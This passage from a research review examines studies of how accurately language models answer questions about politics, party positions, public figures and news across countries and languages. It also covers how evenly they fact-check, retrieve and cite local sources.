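The average relative error for Europe and Central Asia was 0.321, almost the same as for North America, while for sub-Saharan Africa it was 0.461. The error rose steadily as income fell, from 0.346 for the richest group of countries to 0.480 for the poorest. The 15 countries with the lowest errors were all rich, and 13 were in Europe. The 15 with the highest errors were all poor, and their errors were nearly three times as large. When the researchers sorted countries into groups at random, the differences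 between groups were far smaller than between the real groups for nearly all the models.

But this test covers statistics rather than politics. Only one of its 11 indicators, women's share of parliamentary seats, concerns a political institution. The others include population, unemployment, carbon dioxide emissions and access to electricity. The test does not show whether a model can name a country's main parties.

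The error measure also gives larger errors for small numbers when the answer is off by the same amount. A model that gives 5% for a parliament where women hold 3% of seats has an error of 0.4, while one that gives 45% instead of 43% has an error of 0.04. Poor countries have low values on several of the indicators, such as GDP and emissions per head, so part of the gap may come from how the error is calculated. The correct answer was also a three-year average, which suits population better than women's share of seats. If an election raises that share from 20% to 30%, a model that gives the current figure could be marked wrong.

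In 650 replies, the models mentioned the World Bank, usually as the supposed source of the figure. The average error in those replies was 0.465, no lower than in the other replies, so a citation that a model writes from memory is no reason to trust the number.

Cohere's model, the only one that could search the web, had an average error of 0.416 from memory and 0.231 with search. Search also reduced the difference between its errors on rich and poor countries from 0.15 to 0.02. International statistics are easy to find for nearly every country, so search may help less with questions about local politics.

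### Leaders and wars

*Do You Know About My Nation?* comes closer to politics. Its dataset, XNationQA, covers national leaders, wars, monuments and national parks in nine countries: China, Germany, India, Japan, Mexico, Russia, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. It has 1,760 items, each with four wordings in each of seven languages, for a total of 49,280 questions. All are multiple choice with four options, so random guessing would score about 25%.

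The questions are narrower than the category names suggest. Questions about leaders ask only for the leader's birth year, and questions about wars ask only for the year the war began. The three wrong options are 5 to 10 years away from the right one. A model could get Olaf Scholz's birth year wrong and still know which coalition he led.

GPT-4, released in 2023, had the highest average score of the eight main models. These are its results for the two political subjects, averaged over the seven languages.

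| Country | Leaders' birth years | Start years of wars |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 81% | 80% |
| China | 63% | 94% |
| Germany | 59% | 78% |
| India | 56% | 71% |
| Spain | 55% | 59% |
| United Kingdom | 53% | 77% |
| Russia | 50% | 31% |
| Mexico | 46% | 57% |
| Japan | 46% | 82% |

The United States comes first on leaders by 18 points, but the other countries' scores don't divide neatly into Western and non-Western. GPT-4 scored higher on China than on Britain in both subjects, and barely better than guessing on Russia's wars. The items come from English Wikipedia's lists, and a country whose list includes many obscure wars would get a harder test, so differences between countries may reflect the difficulty of the items as well as what GPT-4 knew. All nine countries are large or rich and have plenty of coverage, and none is in Africa or South America.

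Accuracy varied more regularly with language. GPT-4 got 62% of the birth years right in English, 62% in German and 63% in Spanish, but 56% in Russian, 48% in Chinese, 48% in Japanese and 47% in Hindi. Corrected for guessing, these scores imply that it could recall about half of the birth years in English but only about 30% in Hindi.

Models generally answered questions about a country best in a language other than its own. Western languages worked best even for questions about India, China and Japan, and the models often did better in English than in the country's main language. On average, GPT-4 gave worse answers about Indian history in Hindi than in English.

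The smaller models' results are harder to trust. Mixtral 8x7B scored 89% on leaders in English and 9% in Hindi. Qwen3-14B, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 64% in English, 12% in Chinese and 4% in Japanese. Random guessing would score 25%, so these models must often have given answers that the software could not match to an option, or avoided choosing one. Some of the apparent language gap is therefore probably a failure to follow the format. It is also unclear why Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model than GPT-4, beat it on leaders in English by 80% to 62% when GPT-4 was far ahead on monuments.

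The researchers also measured consistency across languages by dividing the number of leaders a model got right in all seven languages by the number it got right in at least one. GPT-4 scored 28%. This measure understates models' consistency because lucky guesses increase the second number much more than the first. A model that guesses at random in seven languages will be right at least once 87% of the time.

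### Party positions

The largest test of what models know about party positions covers only Germany. It is based on the Wahl-O-Mat and contains 4,788 positions from 64 parties in the federal elections of 2013, 2017, 2021 and 2025. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for the German public sector, includes results for 39 models, which had to say in German whether the party agreed, disagreed or was neutral.

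Always answering "agree" would score 47.5%, compared with 40% for guessing in the proportions in which the answers occur and 33% for choosing evenly at random among the three answers. The best models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o Mini, scored 67.1%, which is 37% of the way from always answering "agree" to a perfect score. GPT-OSS 120B scored 66.7%, Llama 3.3 70B 66.3% and Mistral Small 3.1 64.5%. The small European models had a median score of 31.2%, below the 33% expected from choosing evenly at random.

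As a group, European models did no better than American or Chinese ones. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* points out that a public body therefore can't assume a European model recalls more facts about German parties.

Dalerci and colleagues do not report accuracy by party, though party size probably matters a great deal. Most of the 64 parties have never won a seat in the Bundestag, and each party's replies count equally, so tiny parties supply most of the positions. Accuracy on the Christian Democrats or the Social Democrats could therefore be much higher than the 67% average. Splitting the results by vote share would show how accuracy varies with party size. The Japanese and South Korean pilot mentioned earlier suggests that accuracy would be lower for small parties.

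A model can also get a party's position right by inference. If it has learned that the Greens care about the climate, it can guess their view on coal. The test therefore mixes recall with inference, and inference will work worst for small parties without a familiar ideology. *Polistemics* (2026) offers a way to separate the two, using the Wahl-O-Mat and its Dutch counterpart, StemWijzer. Models receive documents about a party's position, but in one version the researchers replace the relevant passage with the position of the ideologically most distant party. A model that still gives the real party's position is relying on its training instead of the document.

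Tests can also differ in whether they ask about one party at a time or ask for a comparison. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* did both with seven models, covering eight parties and ten policy issues. The models rated how much a single party emphasized an issue, and they also named which of a country's four main parties emphasized it most and which least. The correct answers came from the share of each party's manifesto that trained coders had assigned to the issue.

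| Task | Models | Best constant answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name the party with the most emphasis | 58.1% | 22.2% |
| Rate one party, exact level | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| Rate one party, within one level | 58.8% | 80.7% |

The models were much better than a fixed guess at ordering the parties, but worse than a fixed guess at rating them. Most of the wrong ratings were too high. Models rated an issue as a moderate or core priority in 72.2% of cases, while the manifestos justified this in 33.7%. When the researchers put the coded levels in the prompt, rating accuracy rose to 95.6%, so the models understood the scale and seem to have lacked the facts.

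The likely explanation is that people often write that one party cares more about welfare than another, but almost never write what percentage of a manifesto concerns welfare. A model's answer about which party stresses defence more is therefore more useful to an analyst than its answer about how much a party stresses it. But the test covers only eight large parties, with questions in English. The researchers also excluded one of the ten issues, "economic goals", from the main results because its label was misleading. It is a leftover category, in which a party with a detailed economic programme scores low.

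### How predictable party texts are to a model

Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, did not ask models any questions. They measured how unexpected each party's own words were to a model. As a model reads a text, it gives each token a probability, and an unlikely token costs more bits of information. Perplexity turns the average cost into a single number:

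perplexity = 2 to the power of (average bits per token)

If a model gives every token a probability of 1 in 8, each token takes 3 bits to encode and the perplexity is 8. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

The researchers tested Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 in two sizes and Llama 3.1 in two sizes, each before and after chatbot training, for a total of ten models. The texts were party manifestos since 2018, speeches in national parliaments since 2022 and debates in the European Parliament, in 37 languages. To compare the national parties fairly, the researchers measured bits per character and used texts of similar length for each party, because longer texts are easier to predict.

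In most languages, the speaker's party made a statistically significant difference to how predictable a speech was. The researchers then ranked five party families in ten languages, giving 4 points to the most predictable family and 0 to the least. A model that treated the families alike would give each an average of 2. Social democrats averaged 3.0 to 3.3 depending on the model, and nationalist and radical right parties averaged 0.4 to 0.8. In Portugal, the largest untuned model, Llama 3.1 70B, needed an average of 521 bits to encode a Socialist Party speech and 592 for one by the far-right party Chega.

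These results compare parties within a language, so they don't show whether models have better knowledge of French politics than of Polish politics. Even bits per character can't be compared across languages, since Czech spells in three letters (*puč*) a word that German spells in six (*Putsch*). Predictability also differs from knowledge, because a party with an unusual style will be hard to predict even when the model has good knowledge of its programme.

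Models also translated the less predictable parties worse, but they would not necessarily recommend those parties less. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash advised 6,022 German survey respondents based on their policy preferences. It suggested the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard matching formula did, and it hardly ever suggested Die Linke or BSW, a party founded in 2024. A lack of knowledge about a new party could explain the BSW result, but Die Linke is not new, and the researchers warn that such biases are very hard to trace.

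### Ministers, legislators and institutions

Models can be nearly perfect on basic facts about well-known people. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) found that three models recognised almost all of the public figures tested. Among the people they recognised, they got gender right more than 99.9% of the time, age more than 97% and whether the person was alive 95–97%. The test also included invented names and slightly altered real ones to detect false claims of recognition. A test on ministers would benefit from the same precaution.

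*PolitNuggets* (Zhu, 2026) gave models the harder task of reconstructing the careers of 200 American legislators and 200 cabinet members from other countries. The models searched the web, so this mainly tests retrieval. The main measure is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's claims that were right with the share of the known facts it found. A career step counted as right if the role, organisation and years were correct. The scores cover facts missing from the person's Wikipedia page, which the models received at the start.

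| System | American legislators | Ministers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 0.778 | 0.701 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.768 | 0.712 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.638 | 0.679 |
| Qwen3 80B | 0.510 | 0.412 |
| Qwen3 225B | 0.499 | 0.440 |

All but one of the systems did worse outside the United States, mostly because they omitted more facts. Grok 4 Fast's claims were correct 89% of the time for Americans and 87% for non-Americans, but it found 70% of the known facts about Americans and only 62% of those about non-Americans. Models that wrote better biographies from memory also tended to find more with search, perhaps because they knew what to look for. This pattern is only suggestive because it is based on four models.

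The comparison mixes differences between countries with differences between offices, because it sets legislators in one country against ministers in many others. The list of known facts also includes only those that the systems found and a judging model accepted. If a fact appeared only in a provincial gazette that no system opened, no system would lose points for missing it, so the test may understate how much the systems miss outside the United States.

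Country-by-country tests of electoral systems and constitutions seem to be scarce, though data for building them exists. Zhu drew his ministers from WhoGov, a dataset that names more than 58,000 cabinet members around the world from 1966 to 2023, and the Inter-Parliamentary Union publishes the electoral system and number of seats of national parliaments. A researcher could ask for the finance minister in three different years, the length of a parliamentary term and the rule for electing the lower house. The question has to name the country, because *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found that chatbots otherwise infer it from the language and can get it wrong.

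### Larger and newer models

Larger models usually know more. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) links factual recall to model size and to how often a topic comes up. Larger versions beat smaller ones in the World Bank test. Among European models in the German party test, the median score rose from 31.2% for small models to about 59% for medium and large ones. But the exceptions are big enough to matter when choosing a model. GPT-4o Mini tied with DeepSeek R1, a model many times its size, and Mistral Large 3 scored 61.0%, behind the smaller Mistral Small 3.1.

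Stronger models often have a smaller language gap. On leaders' birth years, the gap between the four Western languages and the three Asian ones was 62 points for Mixtral 8x7B, 36 for Llama 3 8B and 13 for GPT-4. It fell from 36 points to 27 between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, though the newer model's average over all languages did not improve. Better handling of the answer format probably explains some of these smaller gaps.

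The evidence for a shrinking country gap is weaker. In the World Bank test, all 20 models had a gap of at least 0.1 between the regions with the highest and lowest errors, even the best model, whose average error was 0.19. The larger Llama 3.1 70B predicted every Portuguese party's speeches better than the 8B version did, but the gap between the Socialists and Chega grew from 60 bits to 71.

Gaps between regions are smallest on prominent facts, but they can also disappear because the questions about each region differ in difficulty. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), the small Japanese model LLM-JP-8B correctly answered 43% of 341 questions about Africa and 37% of 4,288 about Europe. The questions were not matched across continents, so these scores do not show that the model knew more about Africa.

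Most of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier. The best evidence on newer models is the Nigerian comparison by Afolabi and colleagues, in which even the strongest models still showed a large gap between countries.

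## Testing fact-checking and the sources a model finds

In the World Bank test, web search nearly removed the difference between one model's errors on rich and poor countries, but a claim about a Kenyan governor or a Congolese militia is often harder to look up. Retrieval can fail because the search misses the right document, or because the model relies on a different one or misreads what it found. Fact-checking helps researchers tell these failures apart because they can give the model the same claim on its own, with a search tool, or with the right article.

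### Fact-checking under three conditions

Coelho, Mirza and colleagues ran this comparison in *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025). They used 600 statements from Global-Liar, a dataset with 100 statements from each of six regions, half of them true. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, all released in 2024, and left out Gemini 1.5 Pro because it often failed to use the search tool. Each model had to answer "true", "false" or "unclear", and "unclear" counted as wrong. The table gives the percentage of statements each model judged correctly, first from the statement alone and then with access to Wikipedia.

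| Region | GPT-4o, alone | GPT-4o, Wikipedia | Sonnet, alone | Sonnet, Wikipedia | Llama, alone | Llama, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 75 | 52 | 97 | 74 | 96 | 93 |
| Europe | 76 | 33 | 92 | 69 | 87 | 87 |
| Asia-Pacific | 73 | 42 | 87 | 46 | 84 | 85 |
| Latin America | 60 | 25 | 82 | 40 | 83 | 82 |
| Middle East | 63 | 26 | 85 | 38 | 76 | 76 |
| Africa | 43 | 19 | 66 | 24 | 67 | 58 |

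When the researchers supplied each statement's source article, every model scored 97–100% in every region. The models could therefore read a report about Africa as well as one about North America. But the task was very easy, because the article supplied with a false statement was the fact-check that debunked it. Most rumours never get a fact-check, so these scores are an upper limit on what search could achieve.

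Coelho and colleagues report that accuracy was on average 29.5% higher for the Global North (North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific) than for the Global South (Africa, Latin America and the Middle East). This relative figure matches the average of the nine North-to-South ratios, one for each model in each condition. The average gap is 12.9 percentage points. The relative figure also depends heavily on two of the nine comparisons, GPT-4o and Sonnet with Wikipedia, where accuracy was so low that a gap of 19 or 29 points made the North's score more than 80% higher. In the other seven comparisons, the North's score was on average 14% higher.

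The researchers acknowledge that Asia-Pacific contains both rich and poor countries, so its place in the North is debatable. Moving it to the South barely changes the average gap, which falls from 16 to about 15 points without documents and stays at about 21 points with Wikipedia.

### Why the gap widened with Wikipedia

Averaged over the three models, the gap was 15.8 points when they had only the statement, 21.4 with Wikipedia and 1.3 with the right article. Most of the increase with Wikipedia came from Sonnet, whose gap doubled from 14.3 to 29.0 points. Llama's rose from 13.7 to 16.3, and GPT-4o's stayed at about 19.

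Accuracy fell mainly because the models gave verdicts less often. The study's confusion tables, which count each verdict against the right answer, can be used to calculate how often a model was right when it did give a verdict.

| Model | "Unclear", alone | "Unclear", Wikipedia | Right when it gave a verdict, alone | Right when it gave a verdict, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 66% | 94% | 97% |
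| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 48% | 92% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1% | 4% | 83% | 84% |

With Wikipedia, GPT-4o and Sonnet answered "unclear" far more often but were no less reliable when they gave a verdict. Coelho and colleagues describe both as worse than random guessing with Wikipedia, but this is true only because "unclear" never scores a point. A newsroom that sends every "unclear" to a human checker might prefer GPT-4o with Wikipedia to Llama, which rarely answered "unclear" and called 69 of the 300 false statements true. The paper gives these counts only for all 600 statements together, so they do not show whether the models answered "unclear" more often or made more mistakes on African claims.

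The search tool was also crude, because the model could not search Wikipedia's text. It had to name a page and then a section, and the software cut long sections short. In one example, GPT-4o was checking a rumour about Vladimir Putin's remarks on rich Africans. It asked for two sections that did not exist, the first called "Controversies", then read "Public image" and answered "false". Encyclopaedias rarely record that something did not happen, so a model checking an invented quotation has little to find. Thin coverage of African politics on Wikipedia probably made this worse for African claims, though the study did not measure coverage.

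Two features of the dataset also limit what it shows about regions. The false statements come from the fact-checking service of AFP, the French news agency, while the true ones come from leading news outlets in each region. A model might therefore partly recognise a true statement by its style, or recognise a story from a well-known American paper more easily than one from a paper that rarely appears in its training data. The regional labels are loose. For example, a false claim that Boris Johnson and Mike Pompeo backed independence for Biafra, in south-eastern Nigeria, counts as a European statement.

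The statements date from April 2017 to September 2023, so the models may have seen the articles in training. A new version of the test should use claims from after the models' cutoffs and take true and false ones from the same outlets. It should also report "unclear" separately for each region and add a condition with live web search, which is closer to what people use in 2026. Search may still help unevenly. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) found that fact-checking with retrieved documents cut the misinformation that models wrote on request by up to 53%, but the effect varied widely across languages and regions.

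### Searching the web in several languages

Models that search the live web can still miss evidence that exists only in another language. *CocoonBench* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models released in 2026 on 200 puzzles, each written in English, Chinese and one other language. To solve a puzzle, a model must identify people or places that have no English or Chinese name in the underlying data, and no single language covers them all. One puzzle leads to the town of Čelinac through a church named only in French and a person named only in Serbian. The researchers removed any puzzle whose answer turned up in a single-language test search.

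Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest average accuracy, at 69.7%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the lowest, at 33.8%. In 37.8% of the errors that the researchers could classify, the model searched in some of the languages it needed but stopped too early. In another 32.3%, it covered the right languages but failed to find or connect the evidence, and in 22.2% it switched to a language that didn't help. Just 5.8% came from searching only in the language of the prompt or falling back on English.

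Prompts in the third language, which the researchers chose because it named part of the evidence, raised accuracy slightly. They also made models more likely to follow a wrong language, which accounted for 34.3% of errors with these prompts and 14.4% with English prompts.

These puzzles cover obscure facts rather than politics, and Zeng and colleagues designed them to be impossible to solve in one language, so the scores do not measure how often a question about Congolese politics would need French or Lingala sources. The results do suggest that a researcher testing a search tool on political questions should save its search queries and note their languages. If the model searched for a Congolese minister only in English, the failure happened in the search rather than in how the model read its sources.

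### Whether retrieval systems prefer English documents

A preference for English can arise in the retriever, the software that ranks documents by how well they match a question, or in the model that reads the retrieved documents. *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems* (Park and Lee, 2025) proposes a test for the retriever. The test ranks documents for a question, translates those in other languages into the language of the question, and ranks them again. A document that rises many places after translation was ranked lower because of its language, since its content has not changed.

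*Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) applied this measure and found that retrievers usually favoured documents in the question's language over those in other languages. English documents were the exception, scoring near the maximum and often higher than documents in the question's own language. The paper later corrects these raw scores, so the exact size of the preference is uncertain.

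Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Nepotism*, tested the model that reads the documents. They took 270 English questions from a Reddit forum, each with several relevant English documents, and had OpenAI's o3 write short reports that cited the documents by number. After checking the citations, they kept 792 sentences. They then translated only the cited document into another language, left the rest in English, and tested whether a model reading the sentence would predict the right document number. The content stayed the same, so a drop in accuracy shows the effect of language. The results below cover three of the six models and four of the nine languages.

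| Language of the cited document | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 85.9% | 86.2% | 83.0% |
| French | 77.4% | 79.0% | 76.0% |
| Arabic | 67.3% | 78.4% | 72.6% |
| Swahili | 67.3% | 74.0% | 54.7% |

Across all six models, the average drop from English was about 8 points for Spanish, 9 for French, 18 for Bengali and 24 for Swahili. The researchers call this a preference, but poor understanding of Swahili would produce the same pattern. Either way, the models are less likely to credit a Swahili source for what it contains.

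In a harder version, each question came with one relevant document and one irrelevant one. Accuracy fell when the relevant document was in another language and the irrelevant one was in English, and it rose when the languages were reversed. Irrelevant documents therefore misled the models more when they were in English.

Models do not always favour English documents. When Ki and colleagues translated the question too, models were most accurate in 28 of 48 combinations of model and language when the cited document was in the question's language and the others were in English. If someone asks about Congo in French, the retriever could therefore rank English pages higher while the model favours the French pages it receives. The study tested open models from 2024 and 2025 with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and its questions were not political. Larger models varied less with language, so the strongest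 systems of 2026 may show a smaller effect.

The language of a document can also affect whether a model answers correctly. *MLAIRE* (2026) paired non-English questions with a relevant passage either in English or in the language of the question. Accuracy was substantially lower with the English version, even though both versions had the same meaning.

Commercial chatbots cite many English sources even for questions in other languages. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), English Wikipedia was the most cited source for Hindi news questions, but it received only 3.1% of citations, so Hindi outlets together could have supplied more. For Russian questions, English Wikipedia and the Guardian together received 5.4% of citations, compared with 2.2% for RBC, the most cited Russian outlet.

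### Auditing citations

A citation audit counts the sources a chatbot shows its users. The researcher fixes a set of questions for each country, sends them to each chatbot in English and in the local language, saves the answers and lists every source in them. The researcher also needs to record the conditions of collection. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) collected its Google results while logged in to an account with an English interface and its Baidu results from Milan, and it lists both conditions as possible influences.

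Hezron Ochiel described his African Humanitarian AI Citation Index in *When AI Explains African Crises, Local Knowledge Is Barely Visible* (African Arguments, August 2026). He asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity about conflict, displacement, hunger and other emergencies in ten African countries, and collected 1,083 citations that he could verify. Organisations based in the country under discussion supplied 60 of them, or 5.5%, while United Nations agencies and other multilateral bodies supplied 68.8%. Kenyan organisations supplied 31 of the 60. Somalia had one local citation. Sudan had none, and neither did the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which had 100 citations in all.

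Congo's zero out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, if the citations are independent. They are not quite independent, since one answer can contain many, but Congo's rate is probably below the average for the ten countries. Ochiel suggests several possible reasons for Kenya's lead, including Nairobi's role as a regional base for humanitarian organisations. He could not recover every source from every chatbot, so he checked ChatGPT separately, because he had its sources for all 90 questions. The pattern was similar, with 7.2% of sources local and 70.9% from multilateral bodies. Of 33 answers that cited a local organisation, 28 also cited a UN body, according to *When AI Cites Local Sources on African Crises, Who Else Gets Cited?* (2026).

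Every question in the index was in English, though French is Congo's official language and Arabic is widely used in Sudan and Chad. The index therefore cannot show how much of the shortage of local sources comes from the language of the questions.

Evidence from Hungary suggests that the language of a question could strongly affect which sources an assistant cites. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Information Map* (2026) put the same 20 questions about Hungary to the free versions of ten assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, in English and Hungarian. Hungarian-language newsrooms in Hungary supplied 20.3% of the citations when the questions were in Hungarian and 3.7% when they were in English. English-language outlets about Hungary, such as Daily News Hungary, supplied 2.2% for questions in Hungarian and 7.5% for questions in English. The centre's Romanian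 edition found a similar split. Assistants cited mostly national newsrooms such as Digi24 when asked in Romanian, and the OECD, the European Commission and the English-language site Romania Insider when asked in English.

The Hungarian map also shows large differences between products. EU institutions and Reuters supplied nearly a third of ChatGPT's citations. Mistral's assistant named 518 outlets, the most of any product, but gave a web address for only 12.1% of its sources. Of the 24 answers that displayed no links, 17 were in Hungarian. DeepSeek's third most cited source was TASS, the Russian state news agency.

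The centre archived about 320,000 answers, but the percentages come from a sample of 400 that it coded, 40 per assistant. Differences between assistants are therefore less certain than the difference between languages. EU institutions rank first among sources, with 4.7% of all citations, partly because the centre counted the websites of the Commission, the Council, the Parliament and the EU agencies as one source.

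The definition of "local" can change the result even more. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health in seven languages, first counted a citation as suitable for the user only if the website had the country's own domain. For questions in Twi, a Ghanaian language, 2.5% of citations qualified. Also counting pages in Twi on foreign domains raised the share to 37.6%. A UN page about politics in the local language helps the reader but is still an outside account, so an audit should record a page's language separately from where its publisher is based.

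### What a citation share shows about accuracy

Citation shares show whose accounts a chatbot presents to its users, and whether that varies by country, language or product. Judging whether local sources are cited too rarely requires a baseline, such as how much of the relevant material is local. Ochiel notes that he could not tell how many suitable local sources existed for each question. UN agencies run much of the relief work and publish many of the figures, so even a perfect answer about a refugee camp would cite them most. They would be a more surprising main source for a question about a party congress.

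Web traffic is one possible baseline for judging which news outlets AI systems cite. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found that English-facing outlets made up 26.8% of the news sites it tracked and drew 40.1% of their traffic, but received 61.9% of citations from AI systems. Most of the citations came from English searches, which would favour English outlets anyway. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) reports that language models use less local and less diverse news than ordinary search engines do.

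Neither the African index nor the Hungarian map measured whether the answers were right. A UN page may give the correct number of displaced people in Congo's eastern provinces, and a local outlet may repeat a minister's false claim. Frequent citation doesn't show that a source is reliable either. Index.hu was the tenth most cited source in the Hungarian map, but seven of the ten assistants told users to treat it with caution when asked which sources to trust.

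A link may not support the sentence next to it. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* warns that a site can be cited often but give weak support to particular statements. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) tested four large chatbot platforms and found that most claims rested on retrieved pages, but a notable minority of claims either relied on pages the chatbot did not cite or had no visible support. Counting links can therefore miss local sources that shaped the answer and include others that did not.

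To connect sources with accuracy, a researcher has to check each claim against the ground truth and check whether the cited page supports it. Even then, comparing answers that cite local sources with answers that don't is not enough, because chatbots may find local sources mainly for easier or better-covered questions. A stronger design is to ask the model the same question twice, once with only local articles supplied and once with only international ones, and compare the errors. This would show whether local sources improve the answer or only change which outlet is cited. It extends the third condition of the fact-checking study, in which the model received the right article.

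## Testing answers and summaries about news and voting

Software can grade a fact-check by its verdict. But an answer to a question such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" runs to several paragraphs and can mislead readers even when every date in it is right, so someone who knows the subject has to read it. For questions about one country's politics, the best graders are usually local journalists or people who have run elections there.

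### Grading with local journalists

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union carried out with the BBC, is one of the largest tests of this kind. Journalists judged each answer on five criteria. The table gives one fault they found under each.

| Criterion | What the grader checks | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Names, dates, figures, events and quotations | Perplexity answered that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, when the law does not regulate it |
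| Sourcing | Whether the cited page supports the claim | ChatGPT gave many figures on China's exports that neither of its sources contained |
| Fact against opinion | Whether the answer attributes opinions to the people who hold them | Copilot presented a politician's praise of NATO as fact |
| Editorialising | Whether the answer adds judgements that its source did not make | ChatGPT called Donald Trump's tariff methods "simplistic" and cited a Belgian broadcaster that had not used the word |
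| Context | Whether a non-expert gets a full and fair picture | ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events, but researchers had investigated only 29 of them |

A grader in another country would miss some of these faults. Czech Radio's journalists knew the state of the surrogacy law. They also recognised one of the sites that ChatGPT and Copilot cited, which Czech military intelligence had named as a source of Russian disinformation.

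Each broadcaster put every question to each assistant in a new conversation and saved the text and the links. The journalists judged each answer by the facts on the day it appeared, without knowing which assistant had written it. For each criterion they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. An accuracy issue was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. Checking a single answer could take several hours.

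Project teams then reviewed every significant issue that the journalists had flagged. This removes unjustified flags but does not find problems that a lenient grader missed. It would be better if two journalists independently graded the same fifth of the answers and the researchers published how often they agreed.

### The 22 broadcasters

Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 questions about world news to the free versions of ChatGPT (then running GPT-4o), Gemini (2.5 Flash), Copilot and Perplexity. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their sites lifted the blocks. In total, 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers.

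They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers and at least a minor one in 81%. Sourcing was the most common problem, largely because of Gemini, which had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 15–24% for the other three assistants. The 23 sets of answers, including separate Finnish and Swedish sets graded by the Finnish broadcaster, differed widely.

| Significant issues with | All answers | Lowest set | Highest set |
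|---|---|---|---|
| Any criterion | 45% | 26% | 67% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 14% | 51% |
| Accuracy | 20% | 8% | 40% |
| Context | 14% | 4% | 24% |
| Fact against opinion | 6% | 1% | 17% |
| Editorialising | 6% | 2% | 15% |

It is tempting to read the gap between 26% and 67% as a gap between languages or countries. The European Broadcasting Union warns against this, because it did not design the study to compare either. Chance is the first thing to rule out. Each set contains about 118 answers, so if the true rate were 45% everywhere, the margin of error for one set would be:

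margin = 1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 118) ≈ 0.09

About 19 sets in 20 would then fall between 36% and 54%. The lowest and highest sets are both more than twice that margin from the average, so sampling alone does not explain how much the sets differ.

Differences in how strictly the journalists graded might explain the range. They found only minor issues in 36% of all answers. A newsroom that treated half of those as significant would report significant issues in 63% of answers instead of 45%. One that treated two fifths of the significant issues as minor would report 27%. Fairly ordinary disagreement about which issues are significant could therefore produce nearly the whole range, though the study does not show that it did. Other possible causes are how much material is online in each language, how well the assistants handle the language and how easily they can search a given broadcaster's site.

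One way to separate these causes is to compare broadcasters that share a language. ARD, ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF all graded answers in German, and Radio France, Radio-Canada and Belgium's RTBF graded answers in French. If the three German sets differed as much as all 23 sets do, language would not be the main cause. The ranges were published without the broadcasters' names, so readers cannot check this. In a new study, newsrooms could also grade each other's answers. For instance, Sweden's SVT and Finland's Yle could exchange their Swedish sets.

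### Hard stories and hard countries

The study has little to offer on the countries with the thinnest coverage. Its broadcasters are all European or North American, if Georgia counts as European, and it chose stories that most of them had reported. The questions with the most significant issues, leaving sourcing aside, were these:

- whether Trump was starting a trade war (48%)
- how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake (47%)
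- why the US bombed Yemen (46%)
- how Trump calculated his tariffs (46%)

Two of the four are about Myanmar and Yemen, but the other two are about American policy, one of the most heavily covered subjects in the world. All four involve changing figures or disputed explanations. Only 18% of answers had such issues when the question was whether Türkiye is in the EU. This suggests that the type of story matters more than the country, but showing that would require matched questions, such as one about the death toll of a recent American disaster to compare with Myanmar's.

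Outdated answers were common. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, more than a month after his death. When Portugal's broadcaster asked who had won the legislative elections, Copilot described the 2024 vote and left out the one held the previous month.

Newer systems may do better. On the BBC's questions, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in the 2025 study. The company Forum AI later put more than 3,100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections had at least one factual error. The nearest equivalent in the broadcasters' study, counting minor inaccuracies, is 48%, but the questions and graders were different, so the two error rates don't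 establish a trend.

### Links in English and in other languages

Software can check whether an answer contains a link by searching for "http", so this measure does not depend on a grader's judgement. Across 3,062 answers, including some to local questions, those in English were significantly more likely to include at least one direct source. Georgia's broadcaster noticed that most answers to its Georgian questions relied on English-language summaries, although the prompts asked for the broadcaster's own reporting.

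The study also raises the possibility that answers vary with the user's language or location. ChatGPT, asked in French for Radio-Canada, said the trade war was aimed mainly at Canada and Mexico, while Perplexity, asked in Dutch for Belgium's VRT, named the European Union. But these are different assistants, and each was told to use a national broadcaster's reporting, so language may not be the cause.

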